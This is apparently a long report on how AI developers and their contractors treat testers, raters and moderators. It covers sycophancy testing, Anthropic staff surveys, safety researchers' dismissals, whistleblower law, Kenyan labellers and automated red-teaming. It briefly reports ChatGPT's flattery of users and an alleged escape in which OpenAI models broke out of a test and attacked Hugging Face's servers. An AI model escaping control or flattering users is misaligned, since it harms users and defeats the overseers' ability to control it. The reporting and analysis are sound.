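The testers were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had no automated test for sycophancy, although it was working on one and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers were therefore weighing a measured rise in use against an unmeasured worry. The team could have measured sycophancy in an afternoon by reading 100 pairs of answers, one from HH and one from GG, without knowing which was which, and marking the more flattering answer in each pair. If they had marked HH's in 80 pairs, the result would have been hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, although it would not have revealed that GG was sycophantic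 too.

This is the best-supported case about candor, because OpenAI and its staff agree on the main facts. The finer details come from a few people. Some who talked to the *Times* had the company's permission, but others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

The same investigation reports that in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika, an app for making chatbot friends, use the technology. Colleagues argued that adults should be able to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger's tests may have contributed to these changes, but the investigation doesn't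 establish how much.

In early 2025, OpenAI's safety researchers had evidence from a study that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were also, on average, the worst off. They considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a longer version of the story reproduced by MIT Media Lab. Some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed for months. The objection was fair, since the study could not show that heavy use caused the harm. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add, and much weaker evidence could have justified trying it. The researchers' hesitation resembles a common finding in studies of silence at work, that employees believe they need solid data before they speak up.

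### Anthropic asks staff whether a model could replace them

In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic asked small groups of staff whether its new models could do a junior researcher's job. Its system cards for four of the models give these results:

| Model | Staff asked | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 | Could it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher's work? | None said yes |
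| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | Could it completely automate an entry-level, remote research or engineering job? | None said yes; two thought it came close, with caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tools? | None, by Anthropic's count, after it questioned five people again |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Could it replace one already, or within three months? | One said it already could; four gave it an even chance within three months |

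A unanimous "no" from four people is weak evidence. If half of Anthropic's researchers had thought the answer was yes, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that four chosen at random all said no. A unanimous answer from 18 people is stronger evidence, but if a tenth of researchers disagreed, 18 chosen at random would still be unanimous about one time in seven. The 18 asked about Opus 4.5 were also not a random sample, since Anthropic chose them from the heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They knew the model's abilities well, and they may also have known its failings better than most people, or liked it more.

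The staff gave more generous answers when asked how much more they produced with the models. Half of those asked about Opus 4.5 estimated that it had at least doubled their output, and the median estimate for Opus 4.6 was also a doubling. Both sets of answers can be true, because a tool can double someone's output without being able to work alone. But saying that a model could replace a researcher would have counted towards a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy and brought extra obligations before release, while saying that it was useful had no such consequences for the company.

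The follow-up questions about Opus 4.6 reduced the higher-risk answers from five of 16 (31 per cent) to none. For Mythos Preview, at most five of 18 respondents (28 per cent) gave such an answer. This time Anthropic did not follow up with them and published the numbers unchanged. It said it expected that a conversation would have lowered the numbers, as it had with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic may be right that people misread the question, and some probably did. It also published the uncorrected answers, so readers can judge for themselves. But staff who know which way the company expects their answers to change have a reason to change them that way. Anthropic could test its explanation by having an outsider question everyone again, including those who gave reassuring answers. If misunderstanding were the whole cause, some of the reassuring answers should change too.

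These figures come from Anthropic itself, and no respondent appears to have complained about pressure. They are still more useful than most press reports in one way, because Anthropic says how many people it asked.

### Two warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers said that OpenAI added no security measures, according to a shortened version of the story in Business Standard.

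In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents working together, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opens a lawsuit against OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks and realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

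The emails are strong evidence that the warning reached people who could act on it, and that those people cited the schedule as their reason for going ahead. It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, because that depends on what the two employees wanted the company to watch for and whether anyone would have stopped the test in time. According to a summary of the story in the Singaporean newspaper *The Straits Times*, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

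Hindsight also affects which warnings become known. Managers at a large company probably set aside many employee concerns, and no harm follows. After an attack, reporters look for the people who predicted it. The two employees may have been unusually perceptive, or just two of many who worried about different things. The executives' reply is troubling either way, because a deadline is not evidence that a test is safe.

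### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A tester who sees a company ignore a warning learns that speaking up may be useless. Dismissals can also make speaking up seem dangerous, whatever the employer's reasons. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that an investigation had found they broke its rules on confidential material (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

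Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang had managed safety programmes and helped lead the company's work on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

A week later, the three replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's oversight committees. They denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press and believed they had acted within their jobs. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons two of them say the company gave for firing them. Korbak said he was told in conversation, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was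 my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

Wang says the executive had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. She says the two inboxes appeared as one, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

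OpenAI rejected this the next day, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

Outsiders can't yet decide between the two accounts, although they overlap. Wang agrees that she opened a message she was not meant to read, and Korbak agrees that the company objected to how he shared information. The main disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies "clear" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), while the researchers write that OpenAI was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as they worked. A dated copy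 of the policy on sharing material with outside evaluators would do much to settle this for Korbak. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about individuals, but those reasons don't apply to a general rule.

If OpenAI had named a forbidden act, the remaining staff could also have avoided that act and kept talking to evaluators. Without that detail, a cautious employee may avoid evaluators altogether. The researchers say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, which is plausible, but the researchers have a stake in the dispute. They asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help even if the company was right about all three.

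Earlier disputes at OpenAI make some staff more distrustful. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8* discusses the 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he lost his job after giving the board a memo criticising the company's security and sharing a document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his departure. That spring the company also dropped exit agreements under which former staff could lose their shares if they criticised it. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for better whistleblower protection.

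### Which of these people the law would protect

California answered part of that request with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate.

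The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

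These conditions would exclude most of the people in the cases above. An xAI tutor who complains about sexual images is unlikely to be responsible for addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer who red-teams one Friday a quarter may not count as responsible either. The Model Behavior team might have had trouble showing that flattery could hurt 50 people in one incident, even though lawsuits have since linked ChatGPT to several deaths. The definition also doesn't cover contractors.

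The two employees who warned about monitoring have a stronger claim, if their jobs included managing such risks. They wrote to their superiors about models that might slip out of control. But they complained that executives had ignored them, not punished them, and the law does not require executives to agree with a warning. The law does require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and pass the reports to directors at least quarterly. The updates address a weakness of Boeing's system, whose users did not always learn what had happened to their reports.

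The three dismissed researchers probably held jobs the law covers, but independent evaluators like METR are not on its list of recipients, so sharing information with one is not protected in itself. The researchers would have to show that a protected report, such as a warning to a manager, had contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is demanding, and the obvious way to meet it would be to show a documented breach of a written policy.

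New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section because legislators removed the one in an early version of the bill. Staff in New York would rely on the state's general labour law, which is broader than SB 53. It covers employees in any role, former employees and some independent contractors. It protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The RAISE Act helps indirectly by creating new duties, since a tester who reports that a company has broken one of them is reporting a breach of the law.

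New York's general law also protects people who refuse to take part in such activities, and California has a narrower rule for employees who refuse to break the law. Neither is likely to help an engineer who does not want to spend a day writing racist abuse, because red-teaming is normally legal and is meant to make the public safer. A right to refuse it would have to come from a contract, a company policy or the rules on workplace health.

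### Why the cases cannot be counted

A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. If a company said that it never launched a model over its testers' objections, the HH episode would refute it. But reported cases don't reliably show how often something happens, because they become public only when someone is willing to talk and a reporter finds the story interesting.

Suppose staff at each of two companies raise 40 concerns in a year. The first company acts on 38, and the two employees whose concerns it ignored go to the press. The second company ignores 38, but its staff are so afraid of being fired that only two go to the press. Each company gets two bad stories. A third company, where staff are too afraid to raise any concerns, gets none and looks the best of the three.

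OpenAI appears in more of these reports than any other company. It may treat testers worse than its rivals do, but it also makes the best-known chatbot, and its employees have long argued in public. Employees at companies with fewer reports may be happier, or less willing to risk speaking out.

To compare companies fairly, an outsider would need to know how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, and how many of the staff who raised them still had their jobs a year later. Large developers should already have partial figures for the first two, because SB 53 requires them to keep directors informed about reports made through the anonymous channel, but the law does not require them to publish those figures.

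## Court, pay and contract records on who bears the harm

Payslips, contracts and court orders show what people earned and what judges decided, including for workers who never spoke to a reporter. Most concern contractors, many of whom moderated social media posts rather than tested models. The records still show how much a worker's protection depends on who employs them.

### Four employment arrangements

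A salaried engineer who red-teams occasionally and an in-house rater are both employees of the AI company. Contractors are either outsourced workers, employed by a vendor, or platform workers, such as crowdworkers, who are usually self-employed. The table shows what is usual in the United States, except where another country is named. The row on refusal is inferred from the other terms and from interviews with testers, since no study appears to have compared the four groups.

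| | Salaried engineer | In-house rater | Outsourced worker | Platform worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | High salary | Wage or modest salary | Varies widely; as little as $1.32 an hour in one Kenyan case | Per task or per hour |
| Health cover | Employer's insurance | Employer's insurance, if full-time | Depends on the vendor | Usually none |
| Notice before losing the work | Often none, except in mass layoffs | Often none, except in mass layoffs | Depends on the vendor and its client | Usually none |
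| Confidentiality | Agreement with the employer | Agreement with the employer | Agreement with the vendor, often also covering the client | Terms of the platform, often also of the client |
| What refusing may cost | A manager's goodwill | The job | The job or a bonus | Pay for the task, perhaps future tasks |
| Compensation for mental injury | Workers' compensation, in some states | Workers' compensation, in some states | The vendor's workers' compensation, or a suit against the client | A lawsuit or private arbitration |

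Outsourced workers who distrust the vendor's counsellor may have trouble finding mental health care elsewhere. Gonzalez and Matias cite a figure of 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people in Kenya.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs data workers in Kenya. Around three dozen people labelled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text, which became part of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

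OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors.

Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. The number affects the quality of the labels as well as the workers' exposure. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If they averaged 500 words, reading 250 of them at a normal pace would take almost nine hours, leaving almost no time to choose labels. With 70 passages, a worker would have more than seven minutes for each.

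All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man abusing a dog in front of a child. They could see counsellors but said the sessions were rare because of pressure to be productive. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that individual and group sessions were available at any time. Four people who agreed to an interview cannot show how common such symptoms were in the whole group.

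OpenAI said it had understood that Sama's workers "could opt out of any work without penalization". But the most junior workers, who were the majority, got a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, on top of basic pay of about $170. Anyone who opted out permanently would presumably have lost the bonus, even if nobody at Sama meant it as a penalty.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It moved most of the workers to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the labelling "was a way to provide for our families".

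Sama said it cancelled the contracts because OpenAI's instructions for a separate project referred to illegal images. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Workers said their managers blamed bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. The cancellation protected workers from the material but reduced their income. Paying all three dozen the bonus for the remaining eight months would have cost about $20,000, or a tenth of the contracts' original value.

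### Moderators in court

In September 2018 Selena Scola, a former moderator, sued Facebook over an unsafe workplace, and in 2020 the company agreed to settle for $52 million. Axios' *Facebook to pay $52 million to settle with moderators that got PTSD* (2020) goes a little far in calling the settlement an acknowledgement that the work takes a toll, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and no court found that the work had made anyone ill.

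The settlement covered 11,250 people, who would each get at least $1,000, or up to $50,000 with a diagnosis of PTSD, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Agrees to Pay $52 Million in Settlement With Moderators*. After $11.25 million in minimum payments, the remaining money could have paid the maximum to only about 830 people, or 7 per cent, even before legal fees. Clinical interviews found PTSD in a similar share of Seattle moderators, but a far larger share passed the cut-off on a questionnaire.

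PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* reports that Facebook also had to improve its review tools and make its vendors provide coaching with licensed counsellors. The counselling could help, but experiments on blurred and grey images give little reason to expect much from the changes to the tools. The money went to people who had worked for vendors in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida, and the workplace changes applied only to moderation in the United States (Androvett, *Content Moderators Reach Class Settlement with Facebook for $52 Million*). Moderators in Nairobi who reviewed posts for Facebook got neither. Claims closed on March 14, 2022, according to Top Class Actions, so a moderator who falls ill in 2026 can't get money from the settlement.

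A Barcelona court went further on the question of cause and upheld a social security decision that a Facebook moderator's psychiatric illness came from his work, Insurance Journal (2024) reported in January. The man had worked from 2018 to 2020 for CCC Barcelona Digital Services, part of the outsourcing company Telus International, reviewing material such as beheadings and suicides. The court called stress at work "the sole, exclusive and indisputable trigger" of his illness, according to *Spain: recognition as an occupational injury* by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risks.

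The ruling entitled him to extra sick pay, a much narrower remedy than damages. Telus said it would appeal, and Meta, which owns Facebook, was not a party. The Local reported that the workers' lawyer also told AFP he was seeking criminal convictions of company officials. The court's finding is better evidence that the job caused this man's illness than a survey could provide, but it does not show how many of his colleagues were ill.

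Sick pay may also end before the worker recovers. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes another Barcelona moderator, a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history, who developed PTSD after five years in the job. She had daily panic attacks and constantly feared for her son's safety. Most of her symptoms persisted despite therapy and medication.

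Former Sama moderators in Kenya are suing Meta, although it never formally employed them. Daniel Motaung brought the first case, over working conditions. More than 180 others sued in March 2023 after Sama dismissed them. They say this was punishment for organising and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's case history, *Kenya: Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*. Meta argued that it was not their employer and that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company.

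The moderators have won several rulings but have had trouble getting paid. In June 2023 a judge ordered Meta and Sama to keep the moderators' jobs open and pay them until the full hearing, according to Foxglove (2023), a British campaign group that supports the moderators. The court treated Meta as the employer even though the moderators worked through a vendor. SCL's legal commentary *Below the Filter* describes this as a significant victory. That December, however, a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt for not paying the moderators, DW reported.

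Settlement talks collapsed, and in September 2024 Meta lost its appeal over whether Kenyan courts could hear the case. The moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, more than $8 million each, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The labour court was due to rule on both cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed its decisions (allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case* (2026)). In late April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to a summary in Ground News' *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* (2026).

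The dispute continued after that ruling. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing. Thirty former moderators have brought another suit, for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The Kenyan cases, now more than three years past the dismissals, show that an outsourced worker can take the outsourcing firm's client to court, but only slowly.

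### Contractors who test AI models

Contractors filed the American suit closest to red-teaming, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, in a federal court in California in January 2025. Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers. The contractors said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and child abuse without adequate psychological support, and that people who asked for help suffered for it. They sought damages and a programme to monitor workers' health. Scale replied that it warned people about sensitive content and let them opt out at any time.

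As in the Sama case, the allegations have been denied, and both disputes depend on whether an official right to opt out worked in practice. A vendor could help settle such disputes by recording how often people opted out and what they earned in the following month. Other contractors have sued Scale and its competitor Surge AI for treating them as self-employed. Those suits concern wages, but their outcome could also affect who bears the harm, because employees can usually claim workers' compensation.

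Contractors still do much of this work. WIRED reported in June 2026 that hundreds of them worked on a Meta project that used fake teenage accounts to test rival chatbots. A firm called Covalen managed the project, which was active as recently as April. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* that one round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. One spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts included hundreds about suicide and self-harm and hundreds more about eating disorders. Many were written in the voice of a child in crisis, such as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills.

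Meta called this routine safety work, and it may well reveal how chatbots treat vulnerable children. It also involves speaking as a suicidal child, the kind of role-play that worries researchers who study red-teamers. WIRED's documents show what the contractors sent, but any harm to the contractors is inferred.

In September 2026 Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors could see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal details first but admits that some get through. Most chats are presumably harmless, so this work should be less distressing than reviewing abusive material. But a reviewer who reads a desperate message can't contact its writer and may be seeing it long after it was sent.

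### What employers owe

American law protects workers less well from psychological injury than from physical injury. Federal safety law requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", a standard that hardly fits trauma from reading text. Workers' compensation pays for injuries without proof of fault, but its coverage of psychological injury varies by state. California covers a psychiatric injury if work was the predominant cause, and usually requires at least six months in the job. Florida generally pays nothing for a mental injury unless the worker also has a physical one. Disability law may entitle an employee with PTSD to adjustments such as different tasks.

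In return for workers' compensation, American employees usually give up the right to sue their own employer for negligence. Scola could sue Facebook because she worked for a vendor, whereas a Facebook engineer with the same symptoms would probably have had only a compensation claim. Outsourced workers are worse off in most ways, but they may have more legal power over the client than its own staff do.

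In the European Union, a 1989 directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Employers must assess the risks, including those to mental health. National law determines who gets compensation. A newer directive makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status and bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that endanger mental health. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law.

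British employers must protect employees' health, including mental health, as far as is reasonably practicable, and must assess the risk of work-related stress. An employee who sues for negligence over a psychiatric injury must also show that the employer could have foreseen it. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may usually assume that employees can cope with the normal pressures of the job, unless the employer knows of a particular problem. It added that an employer who offers a confidential counselling service is unlikely to be at fault, but later judges have warned that such a service is not always enough.

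Under this test, an engineer who hides nightmares from a manager to protect a promotion may also weaken a later claim. A full-time red-teamer should have an easier case because the work itself makes the danger obvious. Australia's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the case of a lawyer who developed PTSD after prosecuting sexual offences, many of them against children.

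### Outsourcing the work or keeping it in-house

A company that wants to spare its engineers can send the work to a vendor. The vendor can hire people who applied for this job, train them and employ counsellors who understand the work. Managers at the company no longer see which engineers refuse. Outsiders may also report faults more freely because they have no friends on the product team.

However, outsourced workers have managers too, and those managers depend on the client. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced the layoffs in April 2026 after failing to keep a contract with Meta. It is reasonable to infer that people in such a position will hesitate to refuse a task or send the client bad news. The client may also not know how the vendor treats its workers. OpenAI, for example, had to rely on its "understanding" that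 Sama's workers could opt out.

Keeping the work in-house gives testers better pay and health cover, and puts them near the engineers who can fix what they find. It also makes those who profit from the model responsible for looking after its testers. The drawback is that managers have power over the testers' careers.

Most disturbing work seems better kept in-house, provided that the company hires people for the purpose and keeps their line managers from seeing who refuses. A company can change its reporting lines in a week, but it can't easily give a worker in Nairobi savings or another job offer. Some testing will still need outsiders, for instance in languages that nobody on staff speaks. The contract could guarantee these workers the same hourly pay, including any bonus, if they opt out, and a period of paid work after the project ends. It could also let the client talk to them without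 their managers present.

### Letting models do the testing

The third option is to have models write the attacks and grade the replies. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Staff don't have to invent the abuse themselves or risk a promotion over the scores they give. But an employee still writes the grading model's instructions and decides what score counts as a failure, so a manager who wants a good result needs to pressure only one or two people.

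Companies still use human readers. The Meta project ran for months after Petri's release, and OpenAI's reviewers were at work in September 2026. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, and its STEM Fellows helped with red-teaming that year. These examples show that people still do a lot of this reading, but companies would have to publish the hours people spend on disturbing material to show whether the total is rising or falling.

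Automation may also reduce how much people read by far more than it reduces how much harmful material they see. Suppose a model produces 100,000 answers, of which 3,000 are harmful. A grading model flags 2,700 of the harmful answers and, by mistake, 300 harmless ones. People check all 3,000 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the rest. They read 4,000 answers instead of 100,000, a fall of 96 per cent, but they still see about 2,700 harmful ones, a fall of only about 10 per cent. The harmful share of what they read rises from 3 per cent to about 68 per cent.

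To spare people from reading harmful answers, the company has to accept the grader's label on most of the flagged answers without checking it. If people checked only 300 of them, they would see about 270 harmful answers, which is enough to estimate how often the grader's flags are wrong. Its misses are harder to measure. The random 1,000 would contain about three harmful answers, and with a count that low, the full set could plausibly contain anywhere from about 60 to 850 misses. Narrowing that range would mean reading thousands more answers, but nearly all of them would be harmless, so the work would be tedious rather than distressing.

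Automated testing is therefore most useful for known kinds of harm, where people have already agreed on many examples. People are still needed for new attacks and for judging how an answer would affect a particular group, at least to check the grader.

### Who gets the worst of it inside a company

Disturbing work that stays in-house may not be shared equally. Junior staff have less standing to refuse it, and Gonzalez and Matias cite research in which younger workers tended to be more distressed after trauma. That research covers other occupations, so applying it to AI companies is an inference.

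No study shows that staff on work visas do more red-teaming than their colleagues, but a company could check by comparing its red-teaming rota with its personnel records. Visa holders are vulnerable because losing their job can force them to leave the country. In the United States, someone who loses a job while on an H-1B visa, which many technology workers hold, generally has up to 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave. BHRRC cites a report that migrant moderators in Kenya would also have to leave if dismissed, and would so lose access to the courts.

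Some workers have to review material about their own community. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Sama moderator, referred to as Wabe, who came across his own friends in the material within weeks of starting. Companies hire moderators for their knowledge of a language and region, which makes such encounters more likely. An AI tester is less likely to see a friend, but may have to read insults that people have shouted at them in the street.

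The imbalance can be large. Suppose a team of 30 includes two Muslims, and the company needs ten hours of testing for anti-Muslim abuse, half of it by Muslims. Each of the two does two and a half hours, while the other 28 do about 11 minutes each. If the company repeats the test for every new version of the model, the two will soon have read far more abuse than anyone else, all of it aimed at them.

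In the United States, choosing them for their religion could also be illegal. In *Ferrill v. Parker Group* (1999), a federal appeals court held a telephone campaign firm liable for assigning Black employees to call Black voters and white employees to call white ones, even though the firm meant no hostility. A general invitation would be safer than asking the two directly, as long as nobody expects them to accept. The company could also pay outside experts from the same community, let them stop without losing the fee, and ask the two employees to review only the answers the experts disagree on.
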